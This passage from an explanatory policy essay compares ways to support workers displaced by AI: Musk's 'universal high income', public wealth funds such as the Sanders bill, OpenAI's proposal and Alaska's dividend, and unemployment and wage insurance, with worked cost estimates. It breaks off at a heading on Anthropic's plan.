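The price level is an average, so it can fall while the most important item in a household's budget becomes more expensive. Dramé (2026), in *What Would Henry George Say?*, accepts Musk's reasoning for goods whose supply can grow to meet demand, but the reasoning fails for land because nobody can make more of it.

Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year and spends $15,000 on rent and $35,000 on goods. Average incomes then double and robots quadruple the supply of goods, but the city has no room for more homes. If people still spend 30 percent of their income on rent, total spending on the same homes doubles, and the household's rent rises to $30,000. Spending on goods also doubles, but the supply has quadrupled, so their prices halve. The household's old budget would cost $47,500 at the new prices, so the measured cost of living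 would fall by 5 percent.

A household whose income had doubled could keep the same home and buy four times as many goods. But a worker who received a payment of $25,000 in place of a $50,000 wage could not cover the rent, even though prices had fallen on average.

Pratyush Rai, who runs the company Merlin AI, made the same point in reply to Musk's April post, arguing that if everyone gets a high income, everyone competes for the same houses and land. Musk's answer about penthouses deals only with the buildings. Robots might build taller towers cheaply, but they could not create more land beside a particular park, or more of the status that comes with living there. A better answer is that people who no longer commute could ease the pressure on cities by moving to places where land is cheap, though it is hard to guess how many would want to leave.

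Dramé's own remedy comes from Henry George, the American economist who defended a citizens' dividend in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). George wanted to fund it from the rise in land values caused by population growth and new technology. A tax on land values would give the public some of the higher rents that would otherwise go to landowners, though it would not add land to a crowded city.

### Is it only a larger basic income?

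Widerquist's complaint that Musk has renamed an old idea is correct under the accepted definition of basic income, which doesn't specify an amount. Payments of $100 a month and $100,000 a year would both qualify if everyone received them without conditions. Santens thinks Musk adopted the new phrase because his fans feared that a basic income would be low and stay low.

Santens does not want an economy in which someone without a job gets $50,000 a year and a doctor earns only $30,000 more, because too few people would train as doctors. He guesses that the best level today is between 18 and 33 percent of GDP per person, or roughly $1,250 to $2,300 a month on his figures, and thinks it could rise as machines take over more work. A payment of $5,000 a month makes sense only when society needs much less human labour than it does now.

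Despite the quarrel over names, Santens and Musk therefore agree that a high payment must wait for more automation. Santens wants to start with a smaller payment immediately, and sees Musk as willing to do nothing until many jobs have gone.

### Would the payment itself cause joblessness?

*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, agrees with Musk that AI will push prices down but denies that it will cause mass unemployment. Labour-saving machines have spread for about 300 years while the number of jobs has kept growing. Translation was among the first occupations that AI affected heavily. Prices fell and customers bought more translation, while translators moved into legal and medical work, used AI to work faster, or left the trade.

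Reason also argues that people will keep a comparative advantage over machines that are better at everything. Because a machine's time is limited, its owner gains most by using it where its lead is greatest and leaving other tasks to people. If this is right, people will have some work, but not necessarily at a wage they could live on. A company that can cheaply build another robot will not pay a person more than the robot costs. Reason's second argument, that customers will still want human contact, is stronger for nurses and teachers than for bookkeepers.

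Its most serious charge is that a universal high income would cause the joblessness it is meant to relieve. As AI removes some jobs, people need to look for new ones, and a generous payment would let many of them stay at home instead. The cash trials support the claim that payments reduce work, but they don't show how much a universal high income would reduce it, since no American trial paid close to $5,000 a month. If people responded to $60,000 a year as the lottery winners did to their prizes, earning 52 cents less for each dollar received, a worker on the average private-sector wage would earn about $31,000 less, a cut of nearly half. This estimate stretches the evidence a long way, and a permanent payment to everyone might have a larger or smaller effect.

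Defenders can reasonably reply that employers in the economy Musk describes would have almost no use for human labour, so it would do little harm if people stopped working. This reply doesn't work for the years before that point, when hospitals and building sites would still be short of staff. Reason's objection would therefore apply to a universal high income introduced in 2026, with unemployment at 4 percent.

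### Does the promise weaken resistance to automation?

Santens points out that Musk wants to sell millions of humanoid robots and self-driving vehicles, which gives him a reason to calm people who fear for their jobs. Promising a very high payment in the future also costs nothing now, and in Santens's view it lets Musk put off the taxes that could fund a smaller payment today.

Politicians on the left have made similar complaints. According to particlenews, Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman warned that the pitch serves business interests, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez asked who would pay new taxes on AI. According to cryptonewz's *Bernie Sanders Questions Elon Musk on Universal High Income*, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Musk how he would fund a universal high income while opposing a 5 percent tax on his $817 billion fortune.

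The economist Gabriel Zucman, of the University of California, Berkeley, similarly dismissed the October share pledge. Americans need billionaires "to pay their fair share" rather than make promises of generosity, he said in Common Dreams' *Top Economist Says Elon Musk Needs to 'Pay More Taxes'* (2026). The first pledge came to roughly 1 percent of Musk's SpaceX holdings, according to the estimate in Goswami's *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (2026). Donors can also stop giving when they choose, unlike taxpayers, who have to keep paying until the law changes.

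None of these critics shows that the promise has made anyone less opposed to automation. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, so if Musk is trying to reassure the public, he has had little success. The more practical worry is that workers who accept automation in exchange for a later payment would have to collect it after they could no longer bargain by withholding their labour.

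Musk's defenders can fairly reply that a forecast is not false just because the forecaster would profit from it. They can add that delaying automation would also delay the output meant to pay for the high income. On taxes, Gioino's *Taxing all 938 billionaires at 100%* quotes a 2023 post in which Musk argued that taking everything billionaires own would barely reduce the national debt. Their combined wealth is $8.2 trillion, about a fifth of the $40 trillion debt.

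That answer addresses the debt, but Sanders had asked about the payments. The estimates in Sanders's own bill suggest that taxing billionaires at today's levels of wealth would raise far too little to fund them. In *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act*, Sanders and Khanna (2026) expect a yearly 5 percent wealth tax to raise $4.4 trillion over ten years. A single $3,000 payment to everyone in households that make $150,000 or less would use $959 billion of that, and $3,000 is less than three weeks of the benchmark high income. A universal high income would require a much broader tax or a much larger economy.

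### What is missing from the proposal

Musk has not named an amount, and the figures people cite, such as Diamandis's $3,000 a month, are not his. Without an amount, nobody can work out what the payments would cost, or tell whether "high" means enough for a comfortable life at today's prices or a small payment at a time when goods are cheap. Barrington notes that Musk has not said who would be eligible either.

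He has not named a tax. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Even Rasley, a conservative editor who dreads a new class of people dependent on the government, names a source of funding. He proposes, admitting that he is thinking aloud, that any AI or robot that displaces a worker should have to "adopt" the worker's family and replace the lost income. His scheme would leave out young people who never found a first job.

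The payments have no start date and no event that would trigger them. Musk presents the cheques as a remedy for unemployment, so unemployment is the obvious trigger, but Santens doubts that this trigger would work. If people who lose good jobs keep finding worse ones, unemployment might never rise far enough to start the payments.

The largest gap in the case for a universal high income is the transition, because Musk has described only the end of the process. A bookkeeper who loses a $68,000 job in 2028 and takes another at $40,000 would not count as unemployed, and Musk has not said what she would receive or when. Santens would fill this gap with a payment that starts near the poverty line and grows as machines do more of the work, perhaps reaching 30 percent of GDP per person after ten years and 40 percent after twenty.

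## The case for owning a share of AI companies instead of receiving a fixed payment

A payment that starts small and grows with automation, as Santens proposes, depends on the government to keep raising it. Supporters of public ownership want people's income to grow without a new vote each time, so they would give citizens a share of the companies that gain from AI. The public would then earn more when those companies do. This is a form of universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive assets rather than a fixed payment.

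### How a share differs from a payment

Suppose an economy produces $100 a year, of which workers receive $53 and owners of capital $47, close to the current split in American business. A public fund owns a tenth of all capital, which earns it $4.70. The government also pays a fixed benefit totalling $4.70. AI then doubles output and halves the labour share. Total wages stay at $53, while owners' income rises to $147. The fund now earns $14.70, but the fixed benefit is still $4.70 unless politicians raise it. A benefit tied to the size of the economy would have doubled to $9.40, still less than the fund earns, because all the growth went to capital.

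A stake in capital therefore insures people against the kind of AI that would hurt workers most. If AI instead raised wages and left profits unchanged, the fund would earn little more than before, but people would need it less.

The other argument is that shares are politically harder to take away than a payment. A legislature can trim a benefit in any budget, but a government would have to tax or seize shares that people own in their own names.

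Gardels, co-founder of the Berggruen Institute think tank, writes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the richest tenth of Americans hold 93 percent of all equities. He would give every citizen an investment account, so that everyone earns the compound returns that now go mainly to the rich.

Someone who holds shares in a personal account and loses their job may have to sell the shares to pay the rent, and then has neither a wage nor capital. A public wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of shares and other assets whose returns can go to citizens, avoids this problem because nobody can sell their part of it. But politicians decide how much the fund pays out, which brings back some of the dependence that ownership was meant to end.

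### Sam Altman's change of view

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has backed both cash payments and shared ownership. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. Altman estimated that after a decade every adult would receive about $13,500 a year, more than the $12,000 benchmark for a basic income.

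A company with 975 shares would issue 25 new ones to the public in the first year, giving it 2.5 percent of the company. Each yearly issue would leave existing owners with 97.5 percent of their previous stake. After ten years, the original owners would hold about 78 percent and the public 22 percent, if the fund and the citizens sold nothing. The public would own half after about 27 years. Because the company pays in shares, the levy takes no cash from a young business that is not yet profitable. Its shareholders bear the cost, because each of their shares becomes a smaller part of the company.

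When the essay appeared, Altman was also helping to fund OpenResearch's trial of $1,000 monthly payments. In 2026 he said he believed in a basic income less than he once had. This is a smaller change than it may seem, because most of his 2021 plan was already based on ownership. He also sounded less alarmed about employment, telling reporters in June that AI's effect on jobs had been "less than many people in our field expected" (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*).

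OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. In the main passage, which Gardels quotes, the fund could buy a diversified set of long-term assets, both in AI companies and in the wider group of firms that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens.

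OpenAI did not say where the fund's first assets would come from, leaving that for policymakers and AI companies to work out together. It called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". According to the technology site The Decoder, the same document recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. Either tax could pay for a fund, but OpenAI has not committed to Altman's 2.5 percent levy.

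### The talks on a government stake

Altman had meanwhile been privately offering something more specific, a government stake in OpenAI, which he first suggested to the Trump administration in early 2025. According to Semafor, he had in mind a cross between Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children.

The idea became public in June 2026, when President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the industry (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance said Trump prefers equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware.

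On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company. OpenAI hopes other AI developers will contribute similar stakes, according to Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Axios's source described the talks as very preliminary, and no deal appears to have become public since. Anthropic separately committed in October to give 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund.

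SiliconANGLE (2026) calculated that a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. That is about $125 for each of some 342 million Americans. If the government kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value annually, each person would receive about $6 a year.

The administration has already taken shares in one company, the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it converted grants to Intel into a 9.9 percent stake, at $20.47 a share. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400 percent, though Axios notes that chip stocks in general had soared. Intel is a weak precedent for an AI dividend. The administration used powers from the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises semiconductor factories, while a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress. Households also receive nothing from a gain in the government's portfolio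 unless the government decides to pay it out.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a compulsory stake ten times as large. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in newly issued stock, giving the Treasury 50 percent ownership. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury. An investor with 10 million of the original shares would keep them, but would own 5 percent of the company instead of 10. Whenever the company later issued stock, for instance to its employees, it would have to give the Treasury an equal amount.

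The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and the public would own half of only the AI business.

The estimate in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* is that the shares would be worth $7 trillion at June's valuations. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. Ignoring those costs, the division is

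$7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 342 million people ≈ $1,020 per person

That is $85 a month. The benchmark payments go only to adults, so a fair comparison requires dividing the $350 billion among the country's roughly 270 million adults, which gives each about $1,300 a year. The table's last column shows how large a fund would have to be to pay each amount at the same 5 percent.

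| Payment | Per adult, per year | Total per year | Fund needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $1,300 | $350 billion | $7 trillion |
| Basic income benchmark | $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | $65 trillion |
| High income benchmark | $60,000 | $16.2 trillion | $324 trillion |

Even $1,020 may be too high an estimate for the first years. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its stock, so the cash would have to come from dividends. If the public's half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies would have to pay all shareholders a total of $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms do not yet make a profit. If the companies paid out 1 percent of their value instead of 5, each person would receive about $205.

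Altman's 2.5 percent levy, applied to the same $14 trillion of companies, would bring in $350 billion worth of shares in its first year, as much as Sanders expects to distribute. However, the public would build up its stake slowly and would have no control over the companies for a long time.

Sanders wants the public to own shares as much for control over the companies as for the money. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and place representatives on company boards. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by leaders in Congress. The board representatives could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Sanders said they could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job loss. At a meeting in early June, Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public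 to own equity but could not support a 50 percent stake. Cappelletti and Kim report that Sanders's team defended that figure because it would give the public decision-making power.

Giving the public power over the companies may reduce the income it receives from them. Investors would pay less for shares in a company whose board can put other goals above profit, and the $7 trillion estimate uses valuations from before any such change. If the commission stopped a product that would replace a million clerks, the clerks would keep their wages and everyone's dividend would be smaller. That could be a good exchange, but the public cannot earn the most from its shares while also using them to slow the most profitable uses of AI.

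BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since 18 June, when the Senate referred it to its finance committee. Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though Sanders can introduce it again.

### What Alaska's dividend shows about yearly politics

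Altman and Sanders both cite the Alaska Permanent Fund. In 1976 Alaskans amended their state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties would go into the fund. The state invests this principal and may spend only the earnings. Since 1982 it has used part of those earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children.

This is unusual among public funds. Norway's much larger oil fund supports the government's budget, and the Texas fund mentioned in Sanders's bill pays for schools.

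Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure included extra help with energy costs. Investment returns explain part of the variation, but politics explains more. A 1982 law set the dividend by a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years. After oil prices collapsed and left the state with a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, and residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. Opponents sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needs approval in each year's budget like any other spending, regardless of the formula.

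Since 2018, state law has limited the yearly withdrawal to about 5 percent of the fund's average value. Legislators divide that money between dividends and public services, and every year they have set the dividend below what the old formula would have paid. The fund holds over $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, or about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. Dividing 5 percent of that equally would give each resident about $6,000, roughly six times the 2025 dividend.

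Most of the rest goes to schools, police and other services in a state with no income tax and no statewide sales tax, so residents still benefit from the money. But a family on $20,000 loses a large part of its income when the dividend shrinks, while a family on $300,000 gains far more from the lack of an income tax.

Sanders's fund would start with about $20,500 per American, a sixth of what Alaska's fund holds per resident. His $1,000 estimate assumes that Congress would pay out the whole 5 percent in cash, but the bill also lists health care, education and housing as uses. If Congress split the money between cash and other uses in the same proportion as Alaska does, each cheque would be about $170.

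Congress would also have to approve the spending each year, as Alaska's legislature does. Public ownership of this kind makes the capital harder to spend, though citizens still depend on yearly political decisions. Alaska's politicians have cut the dividend many times, but they have never been able to use up the principal to get through a bad year, and the state has paid some dividend every year since 1982. Sanders's fund would have weaker protection because it would rest on an ordinary law, which a later Congress could repeal. Individual accounts would do more to keep politicians away from the money, but they would let people sell their shares.

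### If AI companies do badly

A fund that holds only AI companies depends on a single industry. If those companies lost value, people who relied on the dividend would lose income. Sanders's office says that in that case "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government", which is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

A better reply comes from the insurance argument. If AI companies fail because the technology disappoints, fewer workers will need replacement income. This does not hold if AI takes many jobs but its makers still earn little. That could happen if competing developers sold nearly identical systems at close to cost, so that the gains went to the banks, shops and factories using them. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) lists Chinese competition and the struggle for profitability among the pressures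 on Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's proposed fund would do better in this case than Sanders's, since it would also own shares in the companies that adopt AI.

Diversification would not keep the payments steady if the whole stock market fell, but averaging the fund's value over several years would help. Sanders's bill averages it over only one year, so if $7 trillion of shares fell to $3.5 trillion and stayed there, the dividend would soon halve, from $1,020 to $510. With a five-year average, as in Alaska, the dividend would be about $920 in the first year and then decline gradually. But the fund would be paying out 9 percent of its remaining value in that first year, and a fund that cannot sell shares could do that only if it had saved cash beforehand.

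### A regulator that owns part of what it regulates

The federal government decides when some of the most powerful AI models can go on sale. If it owned part of OpenAI, a decision to hold back a dangerous model would reduce the value of its own shares. Axios raised this conflict in July, when the White House was still deciding on the wide release of OpenAI's strongest models. The report of the 5 percent offer came days after the government delayed one of them, GPT-5.6. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Zuckerman also suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation.

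A dividend could spread the conflict to voters. If a safety rule lowered the value of Sanders's fund by a tenth, everyone's cheque would fall by about $100. People would complain to politicians about the smaller cheques, but the benefit of preventing an accident would be hard for them to see.

Owning shares in AI companies would give the government a financial interest in firms it regulates, but it already has one through the federal corporate tax. That tax takes 21 percent of profits and is not generally thought to prevent Washington from regulating banks. A stake in a single developer differs from the tax, which applies to every corporation, because it would give the government a special reason to protect one company. David Sherman of the cloud network io.net told Axios that OpenAI would receive "a government stamp of approval" that its rivals lacked. Equal stakes in all the large developers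 would remove the favouritism but leave the government with an interest in the industry's profits.

Sanders's bill addresses the conflict more thoroughly than the 5 percent offer does, at least as the offer has been described so far. Commissioners could not own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, and the president could dismiss them only for cause. They would have to publish their votes every quarter. The fund could not rescue a failing AI company. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) goes further and argues that critics of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends" of such stakes.

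Half ownership may also lead investors to put their money elsewhere. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that the bill would override the board and shareholder votes that companies normally need before they issue stock. Analysts told The Center Square, a news service, that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push work offshore. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same, but founders could start their next company in another country. The threshold would also give firms near it good reason to stop growing, because a firm with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would give up half its equity.

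Some critics would prefer a plain tax. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, responded to news of the stake with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Others have suggested taking a share of companies' pre-tax income or taxing tokens, the units of text that AI models process. If a fund can never sell its shares, owning half a company brings in about as much cash as a 50 percent tax on the company's dividends. The main differences are that shares come with votes and that lobbyists can more easily persuade the government to cut a tax rate than to give up its stock.

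### How long the payments would stay small

Sanders's office expects the fund to grow with the AI companies until it can support a decent standard of living for everyone. The fund would have to grow to about nine times its size to pay the benchmark basic income. That would take about 23 years if the shares gained 10 percent a year after inflation and the population stayed the same, or about 12 years if they gained 20 percent. Reaching the benchmark high income would take about 40 years at 10 percent or 21 years at 20 percent.

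The companies' $14 trillion market value already reflects investors' hopes for years of rapid growth, so their shares could gain 20 percent a year only if the companies kept exceeding what investors expect. If AI transforms the economy that fast, many workers will lose their wages well before the fund is large enough to replace them. A bookkeeper who lost a $68,000 job in the fund's first year would receive about $1,020 from it, which is less than a week's pay.

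## The case for support tied to work and past wages

Supporters of a more traditional approach would start by helping workers who lose their jobs, such as a bookkeeper, rather than the whole population. They would try to keep her in work, pay part of her old wage while she looks for a new job, and make up some of the difference if that job pays less.

Some supporters of aid tied to work and past wages expect job loss to be temporary, which would make a payment for life unnecessary. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, calls skills "the most powerful defense against technological disruption". Others think that work gives people something that income alone does not. An essay in Democracy Journal argues for "Universal Economic Dignity, Not Universal Basic Income". If the jobs never came back, the first group would have no reason left to prefer this approach, while the second might still want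 government to create work.

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of the wages of people who lose their jobs. The American system dates from 1935, and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, describes it as a reserve funded by taxes in good years to support people in bad ones. Benefits rise with past wages up to a maximum set by each state, so a bookkeeper would generally receive more than a lower-paid cashier.

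Each state runs its own unemployment insurance system, and some provide very little. According to *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, a briefing from the workers' advocacy group NELP, fewer than 13 percent of unemployed people in Kentucky, Florida, North Carolina and Virginia received benefits in 2023. The average benefit in Mississippi was less than $221 a week. Florida and North Carolina stopped paying after 12 weeks, and 55 percent of recipients there ran out of benefits before they found work.

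In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced a bill that would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. Senator Bennet (2025), a co-sponsor, had earlier described a more gradual scale for extended benefits, which begin when regular benefits end: up to 26 weeks at 6.5 percent unemployment, 39 at 7.5 percent and 52 at 8.5 percent.

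With automatic triggers like these, workers don't have to wait while Congress debates an emergency extension. But the problem Santens raised with Musk's cheques applies here too, because unemployment may never reach 6.5 percent if displaced workers soon take worse jobs.

Longer benefits might also lead people to delay looking for work. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic in which extended benefits did little to discourage job searches and helped families keep up essential spending. But employers eventually started hiring again both times, so the research provides little evidence about people whose occupation has permanently disappeared.

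Many Americans lose their health insurance along with their job. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) calls this the main obstacle to a long-term unemployment programme. Workers who stay on their former employer's plan have to pay the employer's share of the cost as well as their own. Someone living on a basic income of $1,000 a month would face the same bill.

### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits generally stop when the bookkeeper takes a full-time job, even if it pays much less than the old one. Wage insurance starts at that point. If w₀ is her old wage, w is her new one and φ is the share of the loss that the insurance covers, her income becomes

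w + φ(w₀ − w)

If φ is one half and she moves from a $68,000 job to a $40,000 one, she would receive an extra $14,000 a year, for a total of $54,000. This makes a low-paid job more attractive, so she has reason to search harder and accept an offer sooner. But she might also settle for a poor job and be stuck in it when the payments end.

The United States ran such a scheme as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme that from 1962 to 2022 helped workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The scheme was much less generous than the formula suggests. Workers had to be at least 50 and earn no more than $50,000 in the new job. They received half of the lost wage for up to two years, but no more than $10,000 in total. The bookkeeper would reach that limit in less than nine months. A basic income of $1,000 a month would pay her $24,000 over the same two years and then continue.

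Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to measure the scheme's effect. People who lose a job just before and just after turning 50 should have similar prospects, but only the older ones qualified immediately. Federal disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, and some people then stop working, which would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore added a second group, from firms whose applications for trade assistance the government had refused, who faced the same change in disability rules but had no access to wage insurance.

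The two groups included 76,500 workers in total. Two years after the job loss, workers in the approved group who were just above the age limit had an employment rate 8.8 percentage points higher than those just below it. In the refused group, the rate was 7.7 points lower for workers just above the limit than for those just below it. The 16.5-point difference between these two gaps is the estimated effect of eligibility for wage insurance. The effect ranged from 8 to 17 points over the first two years and faded to zero after four years.

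Not counting the insurance payments, eligible workers earned $18,260 more over the four years than workers just too young to qualify. The younger group earned $68,630, so the gain was 27 percent. Most of it came from finding work about three months sooner. Eligible workers' new jobs seemed no worse than other people's. They were no more likely to switch industries, although the scheme's early supporters had hoped they would be. Higher tax revenue and savings on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost of the payments.

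These results are unusually good for a labour-market programme, and the study's design is convincing. Hyman and colleagues found no such gain when they repeated the comparison at 55, an age at which disability rules loosen again but access to wage insurance does not change. Schemes in Canada and Germany had weaker results, perhaps because their rules put people off. Canadian workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and German workers had to apply before they started the new job.

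The American results are less certain to hold if the scheme expands greatly. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers did not know which applicants were eligible. If every displaced worker had wage insurance, employers might offer lower wages, knowing that the government would cover half the difference. Some workers would also find jobs faster only by taking them from others. Hyman and colleagues found that the scheme paid for itself, but they acknowledge that this finding leaves out such effects.

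### Incentives to keep workers, and public jobs

Retention incentives are meant to prevent layoffs. Anthropic proposes tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. Current tax rules encourage the opposite. In another set of policy proposals, Anthropic cites Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, who points out that companies can deduct the cost of AI systems immediately but face many restrictions when they deduct the cost of training workers. Credits are hard to target, because a company can claim one for a bookkeeper it never meant to dismiss. Anthropic also concedes that the credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

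Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies to fund training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Government retraining has a mixed record. According to Anthropic, short courses linked to particular employers and industries have done better, with significant income gains for participants.

A job guarantee goes further, because the government promises paid work to anyone who wants it. Suppose public jobs pay $15 an hour for a 40-hour week, or $31,200 a year. A warehouse worker with a worse job could leave it for a public one, so private employers would have to offer at least as much. A basic income also makes it easier to refuse a bad job, but doesn't require work in return.

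The current proposal closest to a job guarantee appears in Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, revenue from the token tax would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Edwards would let people choose between unemployment benefits and public employment, starting with a larger AmeriCorps, the federal service programme.

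Critics of public employment schemes fear make-work, tasks that officials invent to keep people busy. At present, though, there is plenty of useful work to do. An article from Brookings, a think tank, describes a world with small school classes, unhurried nurses and good care for old people at home, all of which would take many more workers. Matching people to these jobs is harder, because a 58-year-old bookkeeper cannot train as a nurse in a month and may not want to be one. The make-work objection would also return if machines learned to do care work well and patients came to prefer them.

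### The AI Layoff Trap

These policies are meant to help workers, but companies may also benefit when displaced workers keep some of their income. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) start with the fact that workers are also customers. A company that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages. The workers then spend less, and other companies lose most of those sales.

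In the model, N identical companies sell to the same customers. Replacing a worker saves s, which is the wage w minus the cost of the AI. The worker recovers a share η of the lost wage from a new job or benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, so each replacement reduces the industry's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The company responsible loses only ℓ/N of this. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. A company automates until the next task would cost more than it saves, which gives the share of tasks

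α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If all the companies decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at (s − ℓ)/k.

Suppose seven companies each pay a wage of $100, AI costs $30, λ is 0.5, η is 0.3 and k is 100. Replacing a worker with AI saves a company $70 and removes $35 of sales across the seven companies, but the company itself loses only $5 of those sales. Each company therefore automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all seven would make more profit if they stopped at 35 percent. A company that held back alone would give up the savings and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs.

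| Policy | Tasks that companies automate | Most profitable level for all together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Benefits that raise η to 0.6 | 67% | 50% |
| Tax of $30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income goes to people with and without jobs, so it adds the same amount to a company's sales whether or not the company replaces anyone. It therefore doesn't change the gain from each replacement or the amount of automation. Wage insurance and other payments to displaced workers raise η, so each replacement in the third row removes $20 of sales rather than $35.

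Companies in that row automate slightly more than before. The gap between how much they automate and how much would be best for all of them shrinks from 30 points to 17 because each layoff reduces sales less. Publicly funded wage insurance therefore limits the harm from automation without slowing it. Company-paid severance does slow automation, because the company saves less by replacing a worker.

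Only the tax closes the gap completely. It charges each company for the $30 of sales that its rivals lose, but with the better benefits the tax could fall to about $17. The tax affects companies the same way however the government spends the revenue, so a basic income funded by an automation tax would avoid the criticism. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against judging every kind of basic income by their result.

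The model is a reason to consider how a payment affects employers, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the problem is. Its basic form has one industry and no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls. Its measure of welfare also understates what consumers gain when AI allows companies to produce more.

### Proof, time limits and missing jobs

A scheme only for people who lose their jobs to AI has to establish who they are. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, federal investigators decided whether foreign competition had caused a layoff. They could demand confidential company records, but still needed a lot of judgement to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. They approved 60.6 percent of petitions over the life of the programme. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, treats the assignment of cases to investigators as close to random. Some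 investigators were more lenient than others, so similar workers could get different decisions.

Job losses would be harder to trace to AI than to imports, for the same reasons that make Goldman's count of AI layoffs uncertain. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids the problem by proposing support for people who lose a job "for any reason". This is simpler and fairer, though more people would qualify.

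Help for displaced workers would still cost far less than a basic income. Trade Adjustment Assistance spent $441 million on 21,286 people in 2021, or about $20,700 each. At that rate, helping the 1.5 million workers Goldman forecasts will be displaced each year would cost about $31 billion, compared with a net cost of $784 billion for Widerquist and Rossbach's poverty-line payment. The comparison favours targeted help only while displacement stays near the forecast and most people find new work.

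If they do not, the time limits become a serious problem. Anthropic cites research showing that household spending drops sharply when unemployment benefits run out. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* adds that many freelancers and gig workers pay nothing into social insurance and cannot expect benefits from it. Young people who have never had a job have no past wage to insure.

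Wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find a new job. In the American study, eligibility brought people back to work sooner but did not noticeably increase the share who ever found work. About four in five found work within four years, whether or not they were eligible. If AI also takes over the $40,000 jobs, the bookkeeper will have no lower-paid job whose wages the government could top up.

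### Anthropic's plan for three levels of unemployment

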